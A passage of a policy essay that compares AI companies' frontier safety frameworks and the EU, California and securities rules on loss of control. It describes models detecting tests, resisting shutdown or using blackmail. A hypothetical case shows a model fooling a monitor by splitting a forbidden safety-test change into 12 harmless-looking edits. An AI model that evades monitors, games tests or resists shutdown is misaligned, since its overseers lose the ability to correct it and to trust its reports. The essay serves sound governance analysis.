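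For now, Anthropic expects this threshold to apply mainly inside AI companies. A model that helps to build its successor could interfere with the successor's training, or with the evidence people use to judge whether the successor is safe. The threshold is unusual because it covers an act that would hurt nobody at the time but would make a later disaster more likely.

The other threshold is for automated research and development. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, apparently because AI is doing the research. Anthropic defines "dramatically" as double the previous rate, so that two years of progress happen in one. In its example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient,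 which together give a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, one year would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

In July, Anthropic added the qualification that the second test is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This is because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and would expect a steady trend to stay steady. The reasoning is sound about speed, but people could also lose control of research while its pace stayed steady, if AI did more of the work each month and they understood less of it. Only the test about replacing staff would detect that, and it might do so late.

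Anthropic then separates what it promises to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

- **Its own plan for misaligned systems** is to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, describing what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how staff monitor them. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than it has previously analysed, it will publish an analysis within 30 days.
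- **Its recommendation for the industry** is that a developer should make a strong argument that its AI will not commit the sabotage described above. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but gives no guarantee, since models may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

For the stage at which AI automates research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic concedes that AI might by then have done much of the research behind the risk assessment, so analysts would have to consider whether their main evidence had been tampered with. Few companies describe the problem this frankly. The same problem weakens the logging plan, because it relies on AI to check the logs.

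Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve a Risk Report if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous. Outside review is required if the trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and important information has been redacted from the public report.

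Until October 2024, a model that could copy itself and survive without help would have triggered stronger safeguards at Anthropic, a threshold closer to the popular picture of an AI escaping. Anthropic then turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that calls for more testing, because it no longer thought the abilities it had first specified justified those safeguards.

The thresholds have also become harder to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. It published a report on sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy,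 though a rewrite of that size had presumably been under way for some time.

Anthropic handles legal definitions in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, mainly its Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025. That framework covers sabotage and loss of control, along with cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. The company still uses the Responsible Scaling Policy to explain which dangers it considers most important.

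### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The third is closest to loss of control. A model has High capability for self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It has Critical capability if it can carry out AI research without people, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in about a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months.

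OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This condition for stopping is more definite than anything in the vision statements that Altman signed.

However, OpenAI attached the condition to research ability. The behaviours that most people would recognise as losing control (autonomous replication, hiding abilities during tests and undermining safeguards) are "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave the subject more prominence. Model autonomy was one of its four main categories and included a model's ability to copy itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a risk now gets thresholds only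 if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Requiring a risk to be measurable is sensible, since staff have to apply the rule. But it makes it harder for loss of control to qualify, because a model that conceals its behaviour is hard to measure for the same reason that it is dangerous.

OpenAI filled part of the gap in May 2026 with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It has risk tiers for loss of control, as well as for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and CBRN weapons, and covers some internal uses in which a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI describes the document as applying relevant parts of its existing approach to specific regulatory obligations. The new framework starts from a much lower level of harm than the Preparedness Framework. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for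 enterprises*, the minimum is more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from one incident. "Severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework begins at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost.

OpenAI's practice has changed faster than either document. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the company's slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early signs that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one type and was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and still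 linked to the 2025 version of the framework. So the framework affected a real decision, but because Astra could make hackers more capable, not because anyone had found that it would resist control.

By November OpenAI had described a stricter routine in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), under which a model must pass one safety review before moving from training to internal use and another before release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use in which the models can operate tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment system. The company wrote that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends on restricting what a model can reach. These are direct measures against loss of control, and outsiders will be able to hold OpenAI to them more easily if it writes them into the next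 Preparedness Framework than if they remain only in a blog post.

### Google DeepMind: reasoning that people cannot monitor

Google DeepMind has changed its account of loss of control more often than the other companies have. Version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a threshold for autonomy (Google DeepMind, 2024). A model would reach it by acquiring resources on its own and using them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

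In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) turned to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. It set two levels for what it calls instrumental reasoning. At the first, a model understands its situation and can act stealthily enough that, without added safeguards, researchers cannot rule out that it would undermine human control. The main safeguard is an automatic monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the second, the model could undermine control despite such a monitor. Google DeepMind wrote that other safeguards might then be needed and that researchers were still developing them.

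This is the clearest description of the problem in any of the frameworks because it specifies the point where the usual safeguard stops working, though it is less helpful about what to do then.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers and widened its treatment of misalignment. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that a misaligned model might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut it down. They explained that Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are manageable, before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it would also do this before large-scale internal use.

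Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the latest, on 17 April 2026. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that the company merged misalignment and machine-learning research into one area of risk and added "tracked" capability levels alongside the critical ones. The analyst thought the framework had improved overall, but found the new governance section thin and thought the company still relied on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

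The merger follows the same reasoning as Anthropic's threshold for sabotage, which is that a misaligned model could do the most lasting damage while helping to build its successor. The merger is better suited to a model that works in a laboratory than to one that runs a power grid or a ministry's computer systems, where an agent that evaded control could cause great harm without doing any AI research.

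### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Meta's first framework, Meta (2025), covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which are risks from people misusing its models. It did not cover loss of control. Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control as a third area of catastrophic risk. Meta identifies specific catastrophic outcomes in each area and judges models against them. It announced the new version together with its safety report on Muse Spark. That model showed a record rate of evaluation awareness, which makes good results on loss of control less reassuring.

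The framework opens with Zuckerberg's vision of bringing personal superintelligence to everyone and also discusses the risk, whereas the July 2025 letter presents only the vision.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has named loss of control more consistently than any other company. In February 2025, it published a draft framework that covered two subjects, malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing. xAI planned to update it within three months but published the next version after six, in August.

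Unlike the other companies' frameworks, xAI's August framework (2025) sets a numerical limit. It requires Grok to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases in the MASK benchmark, which checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. xAI reasoned that specific scenarios are hard to describe, but that tendencies such as deception make losing control more dangerous. A numerical limit has the advantage that anyone can check compliance, but a model that lied in 49% of the cases would pass. A model that is honest in conversation could also still take actions that nobody authorised.

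xAI's December version (2025) added a statement of compliance with California law. In the latest, dated 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) follows the safety chapter of the European code and lists loss of control beside offensive cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) also sets capability thresholds for loss of control, with separate ones for advanced autonomy. Suleyman's essay set no specific limit on autonomy. The framework comes closer to setting one, but Microsoft uses its thresholds to decide on testing, safeguards and deployment, not to define the "humanist" system he described.

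### How the promises to pause changed

A threshold's usefulness depends on what a company does after reaching it. The strongest action is to stop, and the companies have changed their wording on this as follows.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: must "temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind | 2026: will delay in two situations that depend on its competitors | If one company stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace |
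| Google DeepMind | 2024: "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add other protocols | February 2025: a response "may" involve a hold. By version 3.1 the clause had gone | Wider coverage and a more refined assessment of risk |
| OpenAI | 2023: no release of a model above "medium" risk | 2025: may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | The rival's release would already have raised the risk to the world |
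| Meta | 2025: "Stop" development at the critical level | 2026: "Develop with Mitigations" | Protections must keep pace with capabilities |

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its promise had been the clearest. PC Gamer quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company cannot keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, also interpreted the old promise as covering both development and deployment.

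The new version of Anthropic's policy still requires delay in two situations, although PC Gamer was mostly right to report that it replaced pausing with softer language about responsible development. Both requirements apply only to a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

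Neither promise covers the case that seems most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and not all its competitors are safe. This would happen if, for example, one careful rival and one careless rival were each two months behind. In version 3.1 the company clarified that it remained free to pause anyway, as every company already is, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

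Anthropic's reason deserves serious consideration because the danger to the public depends on the most reckless developer as well as the most careful one. If a careful company stops while others carry on, it may lose the money and influence that let it do safety research and argue for laws. A rigid promise can also tie a company to measures that turn out to be useless or impossible to carry out in time. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none will stop, even if each would prefer that they all did. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced on, had not yet arisen.

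The change also fits poorly with Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good. He argues that its responsible practices spread because recruits and customers prefer them, and says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic. A promise to pause might have spread this way. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI had softened their wording a year earlier, so by February 2026 Anthropic's competitors had little example left to follow.

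OpenAI's clause on competitors works in the opposite way to Anthropic's, because OpenAI must meet its own standard unless a rival lowers the general level of safety, while Anthropic must delay only if its competitors are far behind or careful. According to Fortune (2025), the clause allows OpenAI to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival has already released a similar one. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It must also remain more protective than the rival. A company could meet all of these conditions and still lower its safeguards step by step as its competitors lowered theirs, provided it stayed slightly safer than they were.

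Even Meta's old "Stop" rule depended on competitors, though less obviously. It applied only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe that Meta could not prevent by other means, so it would not apply if people could do the same harm with another company's model. Meta's explanation for version 2, that protections should keep pace with capabilities, is a good reason for adding loss of control to the framework, but it does not explain why the most dangerous models should no longer require a stop. Google DeepMind's explanation has the same weakness.

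Meanwhile, companies have paused more often. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had suspended general release of new advanced models and postponed training its next one. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that, before using major changes to its algorithms in training, the company was also assessing whether they would make a model harder to monitor. No threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy triggered these steps. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic now plans a policy on the speed of research, which could turn some of these decisions into rules.

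A voluntary pause protects people as well as a compulsory one while it lasts. But the company can end it for any reason, and outsiders cannot tell in advance whether it will pause again for the next dangerous model.

### One model under two frameworks

A hypothetical case shows how much the details matter. A developer uses a new, unreleased model internally to write and test the code that trains other models. The model makes researchers much faster but cannot replace them, and it showed no misbehavior in its formal evaluations. A second AI system monitors it by reading its reasoning and checking each change it makes. After five weeks, an engineer notices that the model has altered a safety test it was told not to touch. It had split the alteration into 12 small edits that each looked harmless, and the monitor had approved them all.

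If the developer is Anthropic, the model probably meets the threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, because people rely on it, it has access to sensitive code, and it has shown that it can conceal what it is doing. If this makes the risk significantly greater than Anthropic had previously described, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff would also struggle to make the strong argument against sabotage that Anthropic recommends, because that argument would rely on monitoring that has just failed. But Anthropic does not have to stop using the model. Its promises to delay do not apply because the model has not crossed the automated-research threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to keep using it.

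If the developer is OpenAI, the deception falls under "undermining safeguards", a research category with no threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The model's usefulness to researchers matters more, because it probably qualifies the model as High capability in self-improvement. OpenAI would then need adequate safeguards before deploying it, and a monitor that missed 12 edits would be hard to count as adequate, so a release would probably have to wait. The public might hear nothing for some time, since OpenAI ties its disclosures under the Preparedness Framework mainly to major releases. The loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's governance framework could require more, because the model evaded human oversight during internal use.

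Now suppose the next version of the model can do all the work of the research staff, and a careless rival is two months behind. OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. If the rival then released a similar model without protections, OpenAI could consider lowering its own requirements. Anthropic would not have to delay, because it would have no significant lead and its rival would not be safe. It would have to explain the risk, and if it cited the rival to justify going ahead, its board and trust would have to approve.

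Neither framework is stricter in every respect, since the weaker model leads to earlier public disclosure at Anthropic and the stronger one leads to a firmer halt at OpenAI. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the best overall grade but placed OpenAI first for risk assessment.

In practice, both companies might act before anyone consulted a framework. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had introduced tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and pause the activity automatically if the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic had built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. These are the most concrete stopping rules either company has described, but they depend on an alert, and in this example there was none for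 five weeks.

### Extinction and smaller harms

The table compares the latest frameworks of the five companies, and its final column gives the scale of harm each one describes.

| Framework | Place of loss of control | Threshold | What follows | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Under misaligned systems and automated research | Could plausibly commit irreversible sabotage; could replace research staff or double the rate of progress | Public risk reports; delay only in two situations involving competitors | Includes "existential threats" |
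| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Partly under self-improvement; related behaviour has no threshold | High or Critical capability | Safeguards before deployment at High; halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars, and above |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | A separate area of risk | Risk tiers | Safety measures, incident response and reporting | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
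| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Under misalignment, merged with AI research | Critical capability levels | Safeguards and internal review | "Severe risks" |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | A separate area of risk | Specified catastrophic outcomes | "Develop with Mitigations" | "Severe, large-scale outcomes" |
| xAI, framework of June 2026 | A separate area of risk | The August 2025 version used a rate of dishonesty | Measures according to the assessed risk | Harm to public health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole |

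Anthropic addresses extinction most directly. Its policy is about "catastrophic risk", which a footnote defines as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI defined catastrophic risk by economic damage and deaths and added that "this includes, but is not limited to, existential risk". Version 2 replaced that with a definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of casualties. The word "existential" also largely disappeared from OpenAI's vision statements after 2023.

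All the numerical definitions set minimums that extinction would exceed, so it falls within OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks even where the companies do not discuss it. Their safeguards include incident response and reporting, which are useful after an agent has damaged a bank or a hospital, because people can shut it down, repair the harm and change the rules. These measures would not help after a permanent loss of control, so a company has to prevent one by acting on evidence of what a model might do later.

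Three provisions come closest to addressing loss of control: Anthropic's threshold for sabotage, Google DeepMind's level for reasoning that evades a monitor, and OpenAI's provision for models that can carry out AI research without people. All three apply before anyone is harmed. Only OpenAI's requires the company to stop, and it does so based on the model's capability, whether or not anyone has seen the model misbehave.

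## What laws and securities rules require companies to say

Regulators are one reason the newest safety frameworks cover loss of control, but their rules are limited to particular kinds of document. The European Union's code of practice and California's law apply to a developer's framework and its reports on models, and US securities law applies to what a company tells investors. No rule requires a chief executive writing about the future of superintelligence to mention the danger. A company may therefore have to give a regulator a detailed analysis of models that resist shutdown while its founder publishes a letter that doesn't mention them.

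### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", and presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties are broad, and independent experts wrote the code to fill in the detail. In a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts call the code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A developer that refuses to sign it must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way.

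The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes loss of control among the four risks that a signatory must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The chapter defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among its possible sources. The loss need not be permanent or cause any deaths, so the definition covers small failures as well as terminal ones. Google DeepMind used the same three verbs two months later, when it announced version 3.0 of its framework.

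For each risk, a signatory follows much the same steps as in the company frameworks, repeating them with added safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that this process applies to each major decision, including a large training run, so the code takes effect earlier in development than Meta's and OpenAI's promises about release. Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists two exceptions: the developer can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one already found to comply, or it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

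The signatory records its methods in a framework and its findings in a Model Report. According to the law firm BCLP, it sends the report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for these models, before placing the model on the market. The report has to justify accepting the remaining risk and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold, which is more specific than anything Altman and Zuckerberg have given their readers.

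The public may not see it either. The code drafted by Samwald and colleagues requires signatories to publish only summaries of the framework and report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. European officials may therefore know what would lead a company to change its decision about a model, while its customers are told only that it takes safety seriously.

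Most of the large developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the list that the European Commission (2025) published in August 2025. xAI signed the safety and security chapter, which contains the duty to assess loss of control, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta signed none of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. But Meta added loss of control to its own framework in 2026, so a refusal to sign is poor evidence that a company ignores the subject.

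Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

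The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The California State Assembly's analysis lists three ways in which the model might do so:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
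- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The third item includes loss of control in the legal definition, but only if the developer could foresee a material risk of casualties or damage on that scale. A model that only copied itself to a rented server would not meet the definition without that foreseeable risk. The law firm Goodwin (2025) adds that the definition excludes harm from publicly accessible information, lawful activity by the federal government, and cases where the model did not materially contribute.

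Human extinction would exceed the threshold, but a company can comply with the law without using the word "extinction". Passive loss of control mostly falls outside the threshold, however bad the result, because it involves no single incident. California's figures match the minimum in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI probably took them from the statute.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out four main duties. A developer must publish a framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the California Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The assessments sent to the state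 also concern internal use, and the statute exempts them from public records requests.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the incidents that developers must report, which include loss of control that causes injury and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In the earlier example of a model that altered a safety test through 12 small edits, the developer would probably have to tell the state within 15 days if the deception indicated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state would not tell the public anything for some time.

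The documents and their readers are as follows.

| Document | Rule | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and Model Report | EU code | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Framework and report on each new model | California's SB 53 | The public, with some redactions |
| Assessment of risk from internal use | California's SB 53 | The state |
| Incident reports | EU code and SB 53 | Regulators |
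| Risk factors in a prospectus | US securities law | The public |
| Vision statement | None | The public |

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation of SB 53. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of its revenue. A company would probably worry more about damage to its reputation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, notes that SB 53 also protects employees who tell regulators about dangers from catastrophic risk, and an employee may know that a public account is wrong long before an official does.

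Other states have also taken up the subject, including Illinois (SB 315) and New York (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act). New York's legislators first passed a version in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, her office said the agreed text built on California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

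### What a company owes its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public files a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part is the prospectus, which must describe the material factors that make the investment risky. Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

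Investors can sue if the filing contains a false statement or omits a material fact that the rules required. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. This encourages lawyers to include almost everything. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* explains that risk factors inform investors and protect the company from later liability. A company that lists a risk does not necessarily expect it to happen, as Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* notes.

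The materiality test suits ordinary dangers better than extinction. An investor who reads about a lawsuit or a chip shortage can buy a different company's shares, but human extinction would make every investment worthless. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes in passing that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically. A reasonable investor would still want to know about the danger, but mostly for reasons unrelated to choosing shares.

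### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, which let SEC staff comment before the public saw it. In September, before the filing became public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would word a risk factor about ending civilisation.

Wang and Soni (2026) reviewed a draft of Anthropic's S-1 and reported, in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, that few public companies, if any, had ever warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction. Anthropic published the S-1 on 26 October.

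According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems built and run without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said the danger was greatest if the systems were misused, weaponised, replicated or highly autonomous. On loss of control, it wrote that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

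CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors that models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay running, and that such behaviour could have more serious consequences as models gain autonomy. Flaws could also pass from one model to the next when AI helps to build its successors, and might be "difficult to detect or remediate". In the draft that Wang and Soni saw, Anthropic conceded that models may recognise when they are being tested, which significantly limits its ability to judge whether they are safe.

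On the five-part scale, Anthropic's filing rates as "named as serious" for both loss of control and existential risk. Anthropic describes loss of control in its own voice, with examples, but is more guarded about existential risk. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico, says that Anthropic attributes the warning to researchers and policymakers. Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk briefly and "only in the passive voice", and thought it played down the danger considerably.

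In his January essay, Amodei had described AI systems deciding to exterminate people, so the contrast in tone is real. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was even blunter in September, when he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, as The State of AI recounts. Anthropic's lawyers had no duty to adopt one employee's estimate, but an investor who reads "could pose" learns much less about the risk than one who reads Hubinger's statements.

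Anthropic also presents most of these dangers as risks to its own business. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that a failure to manage AI safety could harm its brand, business and finances. The wording sounds absurd beside extinction because the document's purpose is to tell shareholders how they might lose money.

Anthropic devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risk factors, while SpaceX used 38 pages in a filing of more than 250. Page counts are a poor measure of candour because much of any risk section is standard legal text. Wang and Soni found a more informative omission in the draft filing, which did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research. The company had said elsewhere that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July.

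The filing reveals most about the conflict between the danger of AI and Anthropic's business. Anthropic warned that, because its own models now contribute to research, AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models." Yet on Mowshowitz's reading, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability might outpace safety. Amodei's September essay had urged the whole industry to slow down, and the prospectus makes clearer what Anthropic would lose by slowing down alone.

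### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX has owned xAI since a merger announced in February 2026, so its filing covers the Grok models. An executive and a prospectus can describe the same plan differently. Elon Musk called data centres in space "a no-brainer" in January, but according to Reuters, SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that such centres rely on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability".

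SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, lists "AI deception" between sycophancy and consumer protection among the problems its social media and AI businesses could face. It also names the EU's AI Act and the Californian and New York laws, and warns that such rules could "delay or halt deployment" of new systems. The danger to investors in this part of the filing is that regulators might stop an AI system, whereas one of the main subjects of xAI's safety framework is an AI system that people cannot stop.

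OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that the company had made no final decision on timing. The draft is not public, so nobody outside the process can say how OpenAI describes loss of control or extinction to investors. If OpenAI goes ahead with a listing, it must publish the document before marketing the shares.

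### Whether the rules reach a misleading vision statement

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) comes closest to covering vision statements. It bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misstating their compliance with their own frameworks. The rule is not limited to the documents the law requires, so it could apply to an essay on a company's website. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

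US securities law also covers statements outside a filing if they are materially false or misleading and relate to the purchase or sale of securities. But in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main antifraud rule. An investor has to identify a statement that the missing fact makes misleading. Courts also tend to dismiss vague optimism as something no reasonable investor would rely on.

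The invented examples below show how the two laws would probably apply to an essay by the head of a large developer.

| Passage in the essay | California's SB 53 | Securities law |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of losing control | Not covered, because there is no statement to test | Not covered, unless the silence makes something else misleading |
| "Superintelligence will set everyone free." | Very unlikely to be covered | Too vague |
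| "None of our models has ever evaded our safeguards." One did last month, and the author knows it. | Probably covered, if the evasion bears on catastrophic risk | Covered, if investors would find it important |
| "We follow our framework for every model." Staff skipped it for two. | Covered | Covered, on the same condition |

Most of the company texts discussed so far resemble the first two rows. Zuckerberg left Muse Spark's hacking incident out of his August essay, but Meta had already disclosed it, so an investor would struggle to show that he had hidden it. His claim that mass adoption will prove alignment is a prediction, and arguing for it weakly does not make it a false statement. *The Gentle Singularity* and Pichai's remarks in Paris predate the Californian law.

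The European code has even less effect on vision statements. It governs what a signatory assesses, documents and reports, so Zuckerberg could have written the same essay even if Meta had signed the code.

These rules may make vision statements vaguer. A lawyer who reviews a chief executive's draft can reduce legal risk by deleting a specific claim about control, since the claim might turn out to be false and leaving it out breaks no rule. The deletion could also improve the statement if the claim was a boast that nobody could support.

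A company is legally responsible for a vision statement it puts in a prospectus. Anthropic's S-1 includes a letter from its founders, who write that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good" and that they founded the company partly to help the world avoid AI's dangers. Those sentences mention risk only in general terms, but investors can sue over a material falsehood in the letter just as they could over one in the accounts. The protection Congress gives to listed companies' forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. Zuckerberg's predictions about superintelligence can qualify for it because Meta is already listed.

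## The AI Safety Index: grading strategies and public statements

The law barely applies to vision statements, so most of the pressure on companies to be frank in them comes from outside critics. One of these is the Future of Life Institute, which hopes its *AI Safety Index* will create "reputational pressure" on companies to improve their practices by making those practices easy to compare. Two of the index's indicators bear directly on omission: whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of very capable AI, and whether its leaders publicly acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe. They count towards different grades, so a company can earn credit for talking about the danger without having a plan for it.

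### How the institute arrives at a grade

The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and China's Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Microsoft is not included, so the index does not grade Suleyman's essay.

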